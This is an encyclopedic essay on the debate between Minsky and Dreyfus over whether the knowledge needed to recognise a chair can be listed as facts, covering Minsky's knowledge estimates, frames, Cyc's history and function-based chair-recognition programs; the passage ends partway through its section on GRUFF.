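# Minsky, Dreyfus and the chair: can the context needed to recognise an object be written down as facts?

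## The dispute over the chair, and four meanings of "cannot be listed"

The chair is a recurring example in a long disagreement between the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) about what people know when they deal sensibly with ordinary objects and situations. Minsky thought this knowledge, however large, consists of items that researchers could in principle spell out and give to a machine. Dreyfus disagreed, and thought artificial intelligence (AI) built on such items would fail.

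In *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection of early AI work that he edited, Minsky (1968) asked how much a machine would have to know to have common sense. He surveyed the kinds of things people know about, including the properties of space, the uses of a few thousand objects, and the affairs of other people. He concluded that a machine needs on the order of a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave "with reasonable sensibility in ordinary situations". He counted each fact about a thing, or each link between things, as one element.

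Four years later Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quoted this passage at length and replied that "[e]ven a chair is not understandable in terms of any set of facts". He wrote that recognising something as a chair means understanding its relation to other objects and to human beings, which involves a whole context of human activity. The shape of the body, the custom of having furniture and the certainty of getting tired are only a small part of that context.

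Minsky helped found the field of AI and led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT until 1968, when he moved to the University of California, Berkeley. He worked in phenomenology, the tradition of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, which starts by describing how people experience the world. Brey (2001) writes in *Hubert Dreyfus* that Dreyfus came to AI because his students kept telling him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete.

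The research he criticised is now called symbolic AI. Its practitioners wanted a computer system that could reason as well as an adult human, and Minsky predicted in 1967 that the field would reach its main goals within a generation. Researchers used symbols that, like words, stand for things by convention rather than resemblance, and rules that operate only on the symbols' form. A program might contain the symbol CHAIR, joined to the symbol SEAT by a link labelled HAS-PART. The machine follows the link by matching labels, without using the meaning of "seat".

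In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), Minsky and his close collaborator at MIT, the mathematician Seymour Papert, hold only that the equivalent of what people know must be present in some effective form somewhere in the system. They do not require that people be conscious of this knowledge or able to state it. Dreyfus objected even to this weaker claim. People can put some facts about their situation into words, but Dreyfus saw no reason, apart from a prior commitment, to think that those facts were already stored in explicit form before anyone stated them.

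The exchange ran for about twenty years, and its order matters because both positions changed. Dreyfus began it with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1964 and RAND released in 1965. He followed it with a September 1967 article in the *Review of Metaphysics* on the difficulties of building robots. Papert (1968) answered both in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, a scathing memo dated January 1968. Minsky's estimate came out the same year, and Dreyfus's chair passage in 1972. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) complained that the ingredients of most theories in AI and psychology had been "too minute, local, and unstructured". He proposed a larger unit, the frame, which is a data structure for a typical object or situation, with slots to fill and default values already in them.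 Dreyfus criticised frames in a new introduction to his book in 1979, reprinted in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In the section "Uncommon Sense" of *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wrote that common sense is more intricate than most of the technical expertise people admire.

Dreyfus seems to have been the first to use the chair as a test of whether facts are enough. In the 1979 introduction he calls it an example used by Minsky. Minsky did use it in the frames paper, but Dreyfus had used it in print two years before that, in reply to a passage of Minsky's that names no particular object. A chair also appears a little earlier, in the 1971 progress report, where Minsky and Papert remark that nobody needs to remember the precise details of a broken chair, only that bad things happen when chairs have broken rungs. They are discussing what a learner should keep and discard,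 and they draw no conclusion about context.

### Fact, context, background and formalising

A fact, in this dispute, is an item of information with its own definite content, such as that a certain chair has four legs. Dreyfus describes the data a digital computer requires as "discrete, explicit, and determinate". The knowledge-as-facts assumption is the view that one can state everything intelligent behaviour requires as separate, determinate items of this kind. Dreyfus calls it the "ontological assumption" because it is a claim about how the world divides up. He distinguishes it from the psychological assumption, that people actually think by applying rules to symbols, and from the epistemological assumption, that formal rules could describe what people do, however they do it. This distinction matters because Minsky, as Brey notes, did not present his programs as simulations of human thought.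 Evidence that people think in some other way would therefore not by itself refute him.

Context, which Dreyfus often calls the "situation", determines which facts matter and what they signify. He illustrates it with a sentence from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation, "The box was in the pen." Readers who know the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and fountain pens take the pen to be a playpen. But Dreyfus observes that if someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the pen may be a fountain pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens are the same in both cases, but the listener should draw a different conclusion from them.

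The background is the understanding of human life that people rely on without stating it, such as that standing for hours is tiring or that guests expect somewhere to sit. The context changes between a lecture hall and a barber's shop, but most of the background stays the same.

To formalise knowledge is to express it in explicit symbols and rules that any person or machine can apply without further interpretation. The instruction "salt the soup to taste" is not formal. "Add five grams of salt" comes closer, though a machine would still need a way to tell which white powder in the kitchen is salt. Dreyfus traces the ambition to formalise knowledge back to Plato, who, as Dreyfus reads him, denied that cooks working by taste and intuition have any knowledge.

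### Picking out a chair and understanding one

Dreyfus's remark about recognising a chair conflates picking out chairs, which means sorting them correctly from other things, with understanding what they are for and how people use them. One ability can exist without the other.

A person could learn to recognise chairs without understanding what they are for. Someone from a place without chairs might study a few hundred labelled photographs and then sort chairs from tables and stools without a mistake, but believe that chairs are stands for displaying folded cloth. It also seems possible to understand chairs without being able to recognise them by sight. A person blind from birth may have sat in chairs every day, and know when to offer one and when it is polite to get up, yet on gaining sight at first be unable to tell by looking which object in the room is a chair.

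A program that Patrick Winston wrote at Minsky's laboratory is a real example of sorting without much understanding, though it sorted arches rather than chairs. Minsky and Papert describe how it learned from four arrangements of toy blocks, two of which were arches. It came to describe an arch as a prismatic body resting on two upright blocks that do not touch, which is enough to sort many new arrangements correctly. But Minsky and Papert concede that such a description does not explicitly mention a passage or hole, which is what a child with a toy car wants an arch for.

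Dreyfus could have meant the ability to understand what a chair is or the ability to pick chairs out. If he meant understanding alone, a machine that sorts photographs of chairs perfectly is no evidence against him. In 1972 he treats recognition as a kind of understanding. In the 1979 introduction he says more clearly that a description of a chair as a collection of atoms, or of wood or metal components, "will not enable us to pick out chairs", since what makes an object a chair is its function. This is a claim about sorting, so the performance of actual machines can count for or against it.

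### Four things "cannot be listed" might mean

Both sides shift between different reasons for thinking that the context of a chair cannot be listed. There are at least four, labelled (a) to (d) below for reference.

(a) *The list is too long to write in practice.* In the 1979 introduction, Dreyfus names fourteen sorts of chair, from kitchen chairs to beanbags, six ways of sitting, such as sedately or sloppily, and a dozen occasions and places for sitting. If every combination needed its own entry, chairs alone would take 14 × 6 × 12 = 1,008 entries. The difficulty here is labour, storage and quick retrieval. Papert separated such economic barriers, which a hundred man-years of programming might remove, from absolute limits on what any finite machine can do. Minsky's estimate addresses only the economic difficulty. He told readers who doubted his figures to multiply them by ten, which doesn't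 help if the problem is something other than the number of facts.

(b) *The list is infinite, and no finite set of rules generates it.* The second condition matters because a finite set of rules can generate an infinite list. A chair that holds a person of eighty kilograms will also hold one of seventy-nine, or seventy-nine and a half, and so on without end, but one short rule yields all of these facts. Dreyfus makes the same point against Bar-Hillel, who had called the number of facts people know infinite "in a certain very pregnant sense" and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. Dreyfus answers that a machine need not store infinitely many facts, because it can produce new ones indefinitely from a large stock and some rules for combining them.

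A better candidate is the set of exceptions to the rule that one may sit on an empty chair. The paint may be wet. A coat on the back may mean that someone is returning, or the chair may be an exhibit in a museum or in a murder trial. Perhaps any rule that covers these exceptions has others that its author did not foresee. But a complete rule may still exist, even though nobody has found one. Papert had already complained that talk of an "infinity of facts" was too loose to support any conclusion.

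Even a proof of (b) would leave open whether each item makes sense by itself. For example, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no mechanical procedure lists all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else, yet a person can write each of those truths as a separate sentence.

(c) *No item has a meaning apart from the others, so nobody can state any of them separately.* This view is often called holism, and the 1972 passage depends mainly on it. Dreyfus names fatigue, furniture and the body as parts of the context, then adds that they are "no more isolable than is the chair". His later, plainer example is the attempt to define a chair by its legs, back and seat. Legs and backs come in all shapes, and he argues that people can recognise them only as parts of something they already see as a chair. The back of a chair and the back of a cupboard have little in common geometrically.

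If this is right, adding entries one at a time will not work, however few are needed. But the whole could still be finite, and even short. A bishop in chess has no meaning apart from the board, the other pieces and the aim of the game, yet one can write down all the rules of chess together in a few pages. To conclude from (c) that nobody can formalise the context of a chair, Dreyfus needs a further argument that human life, unlike chess, has no such complete set of rules.

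(d) *A person needs skill rather than statements.* Getting out of a low beanbag chair without toppling over is a skill, and someone who has it may be unable to say how it is done. Sitting down at a job interview without looking stiff or careless is a social skill. A reader could learn every sentence in a manual on the subject and still do it badly. The manual might even be short and complete, with each sentence clear on its own, so (d) can be true when (a), (b) and (c) are all false.

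By his own account, Dreyfus moved from an argument about holism to one about skill. In 1992 he described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt" to justify an intuition that symbolic AI would fail. He first argued that people's sense of relevance is holistic and depends on involvement in activity, while symbols are separate and detached. By 1979 he was arguing that the background is "a kind of know-how". He also saw a gap in the new argument, because a defender of symbolic AI could reply that even if people rely on skills, facts and rules inside the machine could reproduce those skills. Dreyfus admits that he suspected this was false but could not justify his suspicion at the time.

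## How many facts common sense would need

Minsky reached his figure of a hundred thousand by introspection. He set specialised knowledge aside, listed the kinds of thing an ordinary person knows about, and guessed how many there are of each kind and how much the person knows about each one. The passage, which Dreyfus reprints in full, begins with the geometry and mechanics of things in space and the uses and properties of a few thousand objects. Minsky then gives round figures for people and organisations. Their lowest values multiply out as follows.

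| Subject | How many | Facts about each | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People known best | tens | thousands | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 |
| People known fairly well | hundreds | hundreds | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |
| People known slightly | thousands | tens | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 |
| Organisations | hundreds | hundreds | 100 × 100 = 10,000 |

The rows add up to 40,000. Minsky gives no figure for facts per object, but ten facts about each of three thousand objects would bring the total to 70,000. That would leave 30,000 of the hundred thousand for space and mechanics.

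He also estimated upper limits on the total. His impression was that one can find fewer than ten areas with more than ten thousand links each. He thought one also can't find a hundred things about which one knows a thousand things, or a thousand things "each with a full hundred new links". Each pair of numbers multiplies to 100,000.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the ceilings limit only the number of things with many links and leave out the many things a person knows a little about. All three ceilings fit the pattern that fewer than 100,000/*k* things have *k* or more links. If that pattern held down to a single link, and nothing had more than ten thousand, the total could be as high as 100,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000), or about 980,000. The round figures are also loose. If "hundreds" means three hundred, and "tens" and "thousands" are likewise tripled,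 each row of the table becomes 90,000 and the four rows total 360,000. Minsky thought a million properly organised elements enough for "a very great intelligence". His tenfold allowance for doubters raises that to ten million, and the figure for ordinary good sense to a million. His own premises need roughly that much margin.

He expected the count to level off because people who try the exercise think of categories quickly at first, then find it harder and harder to add more. The word "new" in his last ceiling points to a good reason for this. Much of what a person knows about the thousandth object, such as that it falls when dropped and can be in only one place, is also true of the other 999. But people may also run out of entries because they cannot recall what they know. Hardly anyone taking such an inventory would think to write that two horses never share a leg, yet programmers later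 wrote down facts of just this kind for a machine.

Minsky saw that such a large store of knowledge would be hard to organise. Building a plausible thesaurus takes immense effort even within one field, and any classification scheme makes it awkward to add concepts later. But he thought it a worse mistake to look for "a fountain of pure intelligence" that needs no such store. Saying that clever people have insight doesn't explain why they are clever. He thought the reason was partly that they manage their knowledge well and partly how that knowledge is arranged, and that the two are probably inseparable. He saw no reason to believe that intelligence can exist apart from a highly organised body of "knowledge, models, and processes".

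Dreyfus answered that this gives no reason for optimism. He argued that people's intelligence does not show that they have solved the problem of searching a huge collection of facts. They may never have had that problem, which may arise only because a digital computer must take in information in separate pieces. He added that a mistake, a collision or an embarrassing situation does not seem to be an object or a fact about an object. This last point is weaker, because Minsky's arithmetic can also include links for events and moods.

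### Janet and the lollipop

Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, tried to list the knowledge needed to understand a scene from a children's story. (ARPA was the US defence agency that paid for much of their laboratory's work.) In the scene, Janet wants Bill's ball. She tells him it isn't a very good ball and offers him her lollipop for it.

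A program that takes Janet at her word goes wrong at once, because the ball is a nice one. Attaching a probability to her statement does not help. Recording that Janet *thinks* the ball is poor comes closer, but she thinks no such thing. The program has to recognise a bargain, in which a buyer runs down the goods so that the owner will value them less. It also needs a model of Bill, so that it can work out whether he will fall for this. (In the story he doesn't.)

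Minsky and Papert then listed, under fifteen headings, what a reader needs to know to understand "just a little" of Janet's story. The list includes time and space; ways of talking, such as persuading and pretending; buying, begging and stealing; ownership; plans and goals; and the value of food compared with that of toys. They spelled out one entry, "angry", as a sample. It lists six causes of anger, including insult and frustration, and six results, including a loud voice and revenge, and ends with "Etc."

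They admit that such a catalogue seems endless at first. "But it is not endless. It is only large", they write, because, as Minsky had argued in 1968, new concepts eventually become harder to add and seem less indispensable. They were convinced that a powerful intelligence could manage in the real world with the equivalent of less than a million statements, though they did not derive this figure from the fifteen headings. They also conjectured that the theory of each topic, such as flattery or bargaining, would be compact once researchers had found the right basic concepts. And they thought nobody would have to finish the catalogue by hand, because a machine that knew enough could learn more by reading, arguing and experimenting. If so, people would only have to supply enough facts for the machine to start learning the rest, which may be far less than the whole catalogue.

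### Minsky's later figures

Minsky's later estimates were larger. Minsky (2000), in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, supposed that people connect each of the thousand or so most common words with thousands of other ideas, making millions of units for language alone. He thought vision, hearing, touch, the handling of objects and social life must each need similarly large structures. Minsky (2005), in *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, allowed perhaps a million items for each important realm of knowledge. Because it is easy to think of a dozen such realms but hard to think of a hundred, he concluded that a machine with humanlike reasoning might need only "a few dozen millions" of items, which is some three hundred times the 1968 figure.

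He used the same method as before, and his figures for people had barely changed. They still multiply to about 30,000, or three per cent of the million he now assigned to a realm. Most of the difference comes from words. Thousands of words with up to a thousand links each do come to millions, but the thousand links are a guess, like the earlier figures.

The 2005 chapter also contains a check that doesn't depend on counting items. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had concluded in 1986 that over any extended period people learn no more than about two bits a second, whether the material is visual, verbal or musical. Over a lifetime this comes to about 4 billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. Divided among thirty-six million items, it leaves about 110 bits for each. Naming two things out of a million and one relation out of a thousand takes about fifty bits, so the two estimates are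 compatible. But Landauer's limit covers only what people take in and can later show they remember, and excludes whatever a child is born with. Minsky has an imaginary student object that sensory and motor skills might depend on much more information, and replies that nobody has a good way to measure such things and that no solid evidence shows anyone exceeding the limit.

### What counts as one fact

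Bits have an advantage over facts as a unit, since it is unclear where one fact ends and the next begins. Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is the largest attempt to write common sense down by hand. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains that Cyc's staff chose what to enter by taking sentences at random and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that the wet head is the horse's, so the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns do not. They then added that a horse has only one head, keeps the same one for life and shares it with no other horse, that the head joins the body at the top of the neck and faces forward, and that it is about a tenth of the body's size. A single link between "horse" and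 "head" in Minsky's count could stand for any one of these statements or for all of them.

The total also depends on whether one counts facts that follow from other facts. To tell a moose from a mouse, a program might store the statement that no moose is a mouse. Doing this for every pair of the ten thousand most common kinds of living thing would take on the order of a hundred million statements. Cyc's staff instead gave the program the biologists' classification of species and a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls within the other. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from what Cyc holds would yield tens of billions of new conclusions. For example, Cyc can work out how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, although nobody typed in that fact.

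The difference is large for chairs, as Dreyfus's 1,008 combinations of chair, way of sitting and occasion suggest. If every one of Minsky's few thousand objects needed a thousand entries, objects alone would take several million, and the 1968 estimate would be far too low. The estimate can be right only if most of the combinations follow from a smaller set of statements, such as a few about beanbags and a few about sitting sedately. Lenat (1995) uses the distinction between stuff and things to show how much one general statement can cover. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A machine given this distinction can also infer that half a chair is not a chair.

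The saving has limits. The staff could generalise "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts", but not much further, because different objects often share an owner, a price or a country of origin. Nearly all such rules also have exceptions that need their own entries (a few animals are born with two heads). One could define the size of common sense as the number of statements in the smallest set from which all the rest follow. But that number would depend on which rules of inference one allowed, and nobody knows how to tell when a set is the smallest.

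Lists of what people infer from a sentence therefore overstate how much they must have stored. Minsky took one such list from Lenat. People who hear that Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips infer that Fred wants potato chips and not wood chips, that the two are a few feet apart, and that the waiter is old enough to work. Probably nobody had a stored fact about this waiter's age.

### Finding the fact that matters

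Even a complete store of facts would not make a machine sensible unless the machine could find the right one in time. Minsky came to think that how people find what they know was perhaps more important than how much they know. He complained that most databases classify things by how they are described, while a person facing an obstacle usually knows only what they want to achieve. He suggested that children link each new piece of knowledge to the goals it might serve, the situations in which it helps, its likely side effects and its common exceptions. But under the 1968 method of counting, each of these links is also an element, so his way of making the store easier to search also makes it several times larger.

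An example from Lenat and Marcus shows how hard the search can be. A program has to work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Six statements are enough for an answer: people love their children; people are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant; happy people smile; a first step is a significant achievement; anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what; and a daughter is a child. The program supposes that the person is not smiling, combines the statements two at a time, and reaches a contradiction after about half a dozen further steps. Because each statement is only usually true, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

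The deduction is routine once those six statements have been picked out. But a store of thirty million statements contains about 10⁴² sets of six. A program can narrow the search by combining only statements that have terms in common, but this was not enough for Cyc. Its general-purpose theorem prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and around 2013 the staff quietly switched it off. Lenat reports that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

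Cyc instead reasons with specialised programs, more than 1,100 of them, up from 20 in 1989. One deals with relations that form chains, such as from city to state to country to planet. It works out every such chain in advance and stores the results, so it can answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way without going through each step. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the staff showed its long chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided it. The staff often turned the answer into another specialised program. So Cyc's makers had to write down methods for using the facts as well as the facts themselves, and they added these methods one case at a time.

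### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat gave his reasons for the project in a 1987 conference paper, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. He argued that a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates to perform a complex task well. It also needs broad knowledge, so that it can cope with the unexpected by falling back on more general knowledge and drawing analogies with distant subjects. He began the work at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and continued it at his own company, Cycorp, from the end of 1994. The first version used frames with slots, much like those Minsky had proposed in 1974. By the late 1980s the staff had replaced the frames with a logical language that could express beliefs about other people's beliefs and later let them confine a statement to a particular context.

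In 1986 Lenat expected to need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. By the mid-1990s Cyc held about a million statements, and by 2017 about 24.5 million. Liu, in *Cyc*, says it eventually reached 30 million rules and cost 200 million dollars. Lenat and Marcus say it took 2,000 person-years. Lenat's higher estimate was therefore right about the labour, but the number of rules was about sixty times what it predicted. At two thousand working hours a year, that is an average of eight minutes per rule. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell.

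Lenat's hopes for Cyc were close to what Minsky and Papert had hoped for in 1970. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's summary of the plan, in which people would enter enough by hand to prime the "knowledge pump", and Cyc would then start to learn by reading ordinary texts and go on to run its own scientific experiments. Lenat predicted several times that this was about to happen, but it never did.

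Cyc did become a working product. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that after 31 years its developers considered it ready for practical use. It had been given facts such as that Isaac Newton is no longer alive, that an apple falls if you let go of it, and that an apple is not bigger than a person. After Lenat died in 2023, Wolfram called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but wrote that it showed the need for more than logic and that he had never managed to use it himself. Liu is harsher and writes that there is no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc, a gap that Cycorp's secrecy made worse.

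Lenat and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, drew a different conclusion from the same history. They hold that Cyc overcame the conflict between an expressive language and fast reasoning, and that its step-by-step explanations give people a reason to trust its answers. But they do not claim that Cyc is sufficient, and argue that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine explicit knowledge like Cyc's with language models trained on text. In his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus writes that Cyc will not be a drop-in replacement for such models, but that the work of getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done".

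Cyc's history is the best evidence there is on meaning (a), that the list is too long to write in practice. One company managed to write many millions of common-sense statements, so the labour is feasible, though it took two thousand person-years, twenty times the hundred that Papert had mentioned. The same history counts against Minsky's figures. In the mid-1990s Cyc passed the million that he had thought enough for a very great intelligence, and it later passed the ten million he offered to doubters. Most of its statements were general rules, each of which should replace many of his links. Yet nobody has shown that Cyc behaves sensibly across ordinary situations.

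Minsky required that the million facts be "properly organized", so a defender can always say that Cyc's were not. That reply would be more convincing if someone had said in advance what proper organisation looks like. Cyc may also have had too few statements. The list is still unfinished after forty years, and Cyc's makers had no way to measure what fraction of common sense it covered. The count kept rising for decades without obviously levelling off, although some of the later entries may be specialised knowledge for customers.

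Lenat and Marcus also write that English can express enormous nuance, but perhaps not what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. If so, it presumably cannot express what a chair looks like or how to sit down in one either, and adding more statements of the same kind would not fill the gap.

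## Defining a chair by its parts and its purpose

Minsky tried the two obvious definitions of a chair in *The Function of Structures*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), and found neither sufficient. "A thing with legs and a back and seat" leaves out the many chairs that do not divide into those parts. "Something you can sit upon" captures what chairs are for, but people can sit on almost anything. Five awkward objects show where each definition fails.

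| Object | Do people call it a chair? | Legs, back and seat? | Can an adult sit on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanbag chair | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doll's-house chair | Yes, a toy chair | Yes | No |
| Saddle | No | No | Yes |
| Toilet | No | No, it has a pedestal | Yes |
| Wooden box | No | No | Yes |

Requiring an object to meet both definitions excludes the beanbag and the doll's-house chair, but letting it meet either one includes all five objects. One could add further clauses, such as that a chair has no plumbing, but each clause deals only with the case that prompted it.

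### Family resemblance and the vanishing chair

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose later philosophy was one of Dreyfus's starting points, doubted that ordinary words need definitions of this kind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he compared board games, card games, ball games and others, and found no feature that they all share. Games resemble one another as members of a family do, where some have the same build, others have the same eyes, and the likenesses overlap. In his frames paper, Minsky quotes a passage in which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn extends the idea to chairs and leaves. A kitchen chair resembles a doll's-house chair in shape and a beanbag in use, though the beanbag and the doll's-house chair have little in common.

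In section 80 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who says that there is a chair over there. The person goes to fetch it, but it vanishes, so it must have been an illusion. A moment later it is back and the person can touch it, and then it seems to vanish again. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules ready for deciding whether such a thing may be called a "chair". We have none, but we do not miss them, and nobody would conclude that the word has no meaning.

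The vanishing chair counts against the view that understanding a word requires a rule for every possible case. It also lowers the standard for machines, because if people have nothing settled to say about such a chair, a program with no answer is no worse off than they are. The fair test is whether a program can imitate people's use of a word "to within the range of variation observed amongst people", as Papert proposed for the word "game".

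Dreyfus had drawn a stronger conclusion in his 1967 article, that recognition from a list of traits could never be as flexible as human recognition. He wrote that two people can be recognised as family without having any "exactly similar traits" in common, because others see the likeness by taking a typical case and imagining intermediate ones. Papert asked what an exactly similar trait is. Suppose two brothers have their father's big nose. If the noses must be equally big, the brothers have no trait in common, but then neither do two photographs of the same brother, and not even the crudest program compares faces that way. If it is enough that both noses are larger than average, a program can measure that. Papert saw no special difficulty in intermediate cases either. A program for solving geometric analogy puzzles already worked out the steps that turn one figure into another, and he asked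 why the same idea should not extend to faces.

Papert admitted that he could not point to a machine that recognised family resemblances as people do. To show what one might learn from such a machine, he imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. An observer would soon find approximate descriptions of its criterion, but might never find the exact one. Reading the program might not help much, because its instructions would look like "MOVEM FOO BAR" rather than "if six edges are seen then …". So a program might be able to pick out chairs even if "chair" has no tidy definition. But the argument also counts against the knowledge-as-facts assumption, because "MOVEM FOO BAR" is not a fact about cubes.

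### A frame for chairs

In 1974 Minsky proposed the frame, a data structure with slots and default values. A chair frame is looser than a definition, because an object can fail to fit it and still count as a chair. Minsky took the chair example from Winston's doctoral thesis. His scattered remarks about chairs suggest a frame roughly like this.

| Slot | What the frame expects | What a mismatch suggests |
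|---|---|---|
| Legs | Four, below the seat and standing on the floor | One is broken or hidden behind something; a strong central post with a base plate will also do |
| Seat | A level surface | A broken chair, if the rest is there |
| Back | Upright, above the seat | A table or a bench, if there is none |
| Size | Right for an adult | A table, if too high; a toy chair, if too small |
| Space below | Room for the knees | A box, if there is none |

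The program needs only a few features, such as a flat surface on legs, to call up the frame, which then directs the search for the rest. Slots that the program cannot check keep their default values. If a desk hides all of a chair except its back, the program assumes a seat and four legs until it finds evidence against them.

When an expectation fails, the program has two main options. It can follow a difference pointer, a link from one frame to another labelled with how they differ. From the chair frame, the mismatch "too few backs" leads to the table and the bench, and the program keeps what it has found out about the legs and the surface. Alternatively, it can keep the chair frame and excuse the misfit. A missing leg may be hidden behind a table, and a central post supports the seat as legs would, although it looks nothing like them.

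Such a network could need as many as *K* × *N*² pointers for *N* frames and *K* kinds of difference, and for ten million frames *N*² is 100 trillion. This did not worry Minsky, because most pairs of frames, such as a chair and a thunderstorm, are too different to be worth linking. He was more concerned that there would be too few links, and suggested grouping frames into clusters, as roads group houses into villages and towns. Each cluster would have one or more typical members, which he called "capitols", and a new object would be compared with those first. Because a cluster can have several capitols, its members need no feature in common. Minsky thought this explained Wittgenstein's overlapping resemblances, and also why people feel they know what a chair is but cannot define it.

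Minsky also placed frames in the tradition of Kuhn's paradigms, the model achievements from which scientists learn their trade. Dreyfus objected that Kuhn had meant something different. According to Kuhn, scientists learn from examples to group things together "without an answer to the question, 'Similar with respect to what?'" Each of Minsky's pointers specifies such a respect, since a bench is like a chair except that it has too few backs. Dreyfus may well be right about Kuhn and about people, but a network of labelled differences could still sort chairs as people do, even if people do not use one. Minsky's paper could not settle this, because it is a proposal and not a report on a working program. He admits that he writes as though it were obvious how a program attaches contents to slots, when it is not.

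A beanbag chair fits almost none of the slots in the table. For unconventional forms like this, Minsky suggested that the program then drop the geometry and check whether the object is "something one can sit on", which would require analysing forces and strengths. The idea of using function was already current in his laboratory. *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures* (Freiling, 1973), a working paper dated six months before Minsky's memo, proposed adding functional properties to Winston's learning program and arranging its models in a hierarchy.

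Minsky saw that the second try would fail for toy chairs, and for chairs so delicate that nobody would think of using them. For these he proposed the "method of excuses", in which the program would respond to "contexts involving art or play" instead of shape or use. His clues that an object is a toy include other things nearby that are also too small, children playing, and a grain unusually large for the object.

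With all this in place, the frame deals correctly with three of the five awkward objects. The beanbag is accepted on the second try, the doll's-house chair is accepted with an excuse, and the lack of knee room redirects the match from chair to box. But the frame also wrongly accepts the saddle and the toilet. The second try that admits a beanbag without legs also admits a saddle without legs. A toilet hardly needs a second try, since its pedestal can pass for a central post and its raised lid for a back.

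### Joining the parts to the sitting body

Twelve years later Minsky gave a clearer diagnosis. In *Bridge-Definitions*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, he wrote that structural definitions are usually too tight and purposeful ones usually too loose. His remedy was to use both at once, "squeezing in from several sides". This goes beyond the failed attempt to join the two simple definitions with "and", because each part of the structure has its own link to the purpose. *The Function of Structures* calls for connections between the parts of a chair and the needs of the human body that they serve. The seat, for example, carries the sitter's weight at a height that lets the feet reach the floor. The legs hold the seat at that height and leave room for the knees, while the back keeps the trunk from tipping over. Without such knowledge, Minsky remarks, we might crawl under a chair or try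 to wear it on our heads.

The links are most useful when a part is missing. In 1974 the lack of knee room only counted against the box. The bridge-definition explains why knee room matters, so a program could work out that a box of the right height will do for anyone who needs neither a backrest nor space to bend the knees. It could treat the beanbag in much the same way, because one shapeless lump both holds up the sitter's weight and supports the trunk.

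Minsky thought this treatment would work differently for different words. "Furniture" and "money" have fairly compact functional definitions and an ever-growing collection of structural ones, while the reverse is true of "square" and "circle". He also wrote that meanings are rarely sharp, because they consist of connections across large networks that keep changing. Verbal explanations are only partial hints, and people also have to learn by watching, working and playing. This comes close to the holism in meaning (c) and even to Dreyfus's emphasis on skill, although Minsky still supposed that all this learning produces a structure that a machine could also have. Neither section mentions Dreyfus, and nothing in them suggests that Minsky was answering him.

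A bridge-definition based only on the needs of a sitting body still cannot exclude the toilet, which meets those needs quite well. To exclude it, the definition would have to include what else people use a toilet for.

### Programs that looked for somewhere to sit

Several researchers turned the functional idea into working programs. Seng-Beng Ho wrote one of the first for his 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. It dealt with idealised, flat cross-sections of objects and assumed that they stood the right way up. Ho (2022) looks back on this work in *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* and reports that a single functional definition covered both an ordinary chair and a Balans chair, on which the sitter kneels with the shins on a pad. He puts the visual difference between the two at "perhaps 90%". If so, the definition by use grouped objects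 that a definition by shape would separate, though Ho concedes that his representation of function had other shortcomings.

The most thorough test was GRUFF (Generic Representation Using Form and Function), which Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer began at the University of South Florida. They drew partly on *The Society of Mind*, but kept only the functional half of Minsky's definition. GRUFF takes an object's three-dimensional shape, described as a set of flat faces, and works out whether the object could serve as a chair. It contains no model of what any chair looks like. *Learning Membership Functions in a Function-Based Object Recognition System* (Woods, Cook and colleagues, 1995) gives GRUFF's definition of a straight-back chair, which requires only that the object provide a sittable surface, stability and back support.

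The program breaks these conditions down into checks of five geometric kinds, which its makers call knowledge primitives:

- *Relative orientation* measures the angle between two surfaces, since a seat should be roughly parallel to the ground.
- *Dimensions* covers width, depth, area and height.
- *Proximity* establishes whether one part is close to another, or above or below it.
- *Clearance* looks for empty space where the sitter's legs and trunk would go.
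- *Stability* determines whether the object stays upright on a flat floor, with and without a weight on the seat.

Finding a sittable surface takes six of these checks, stability takes one and back support takes eight.

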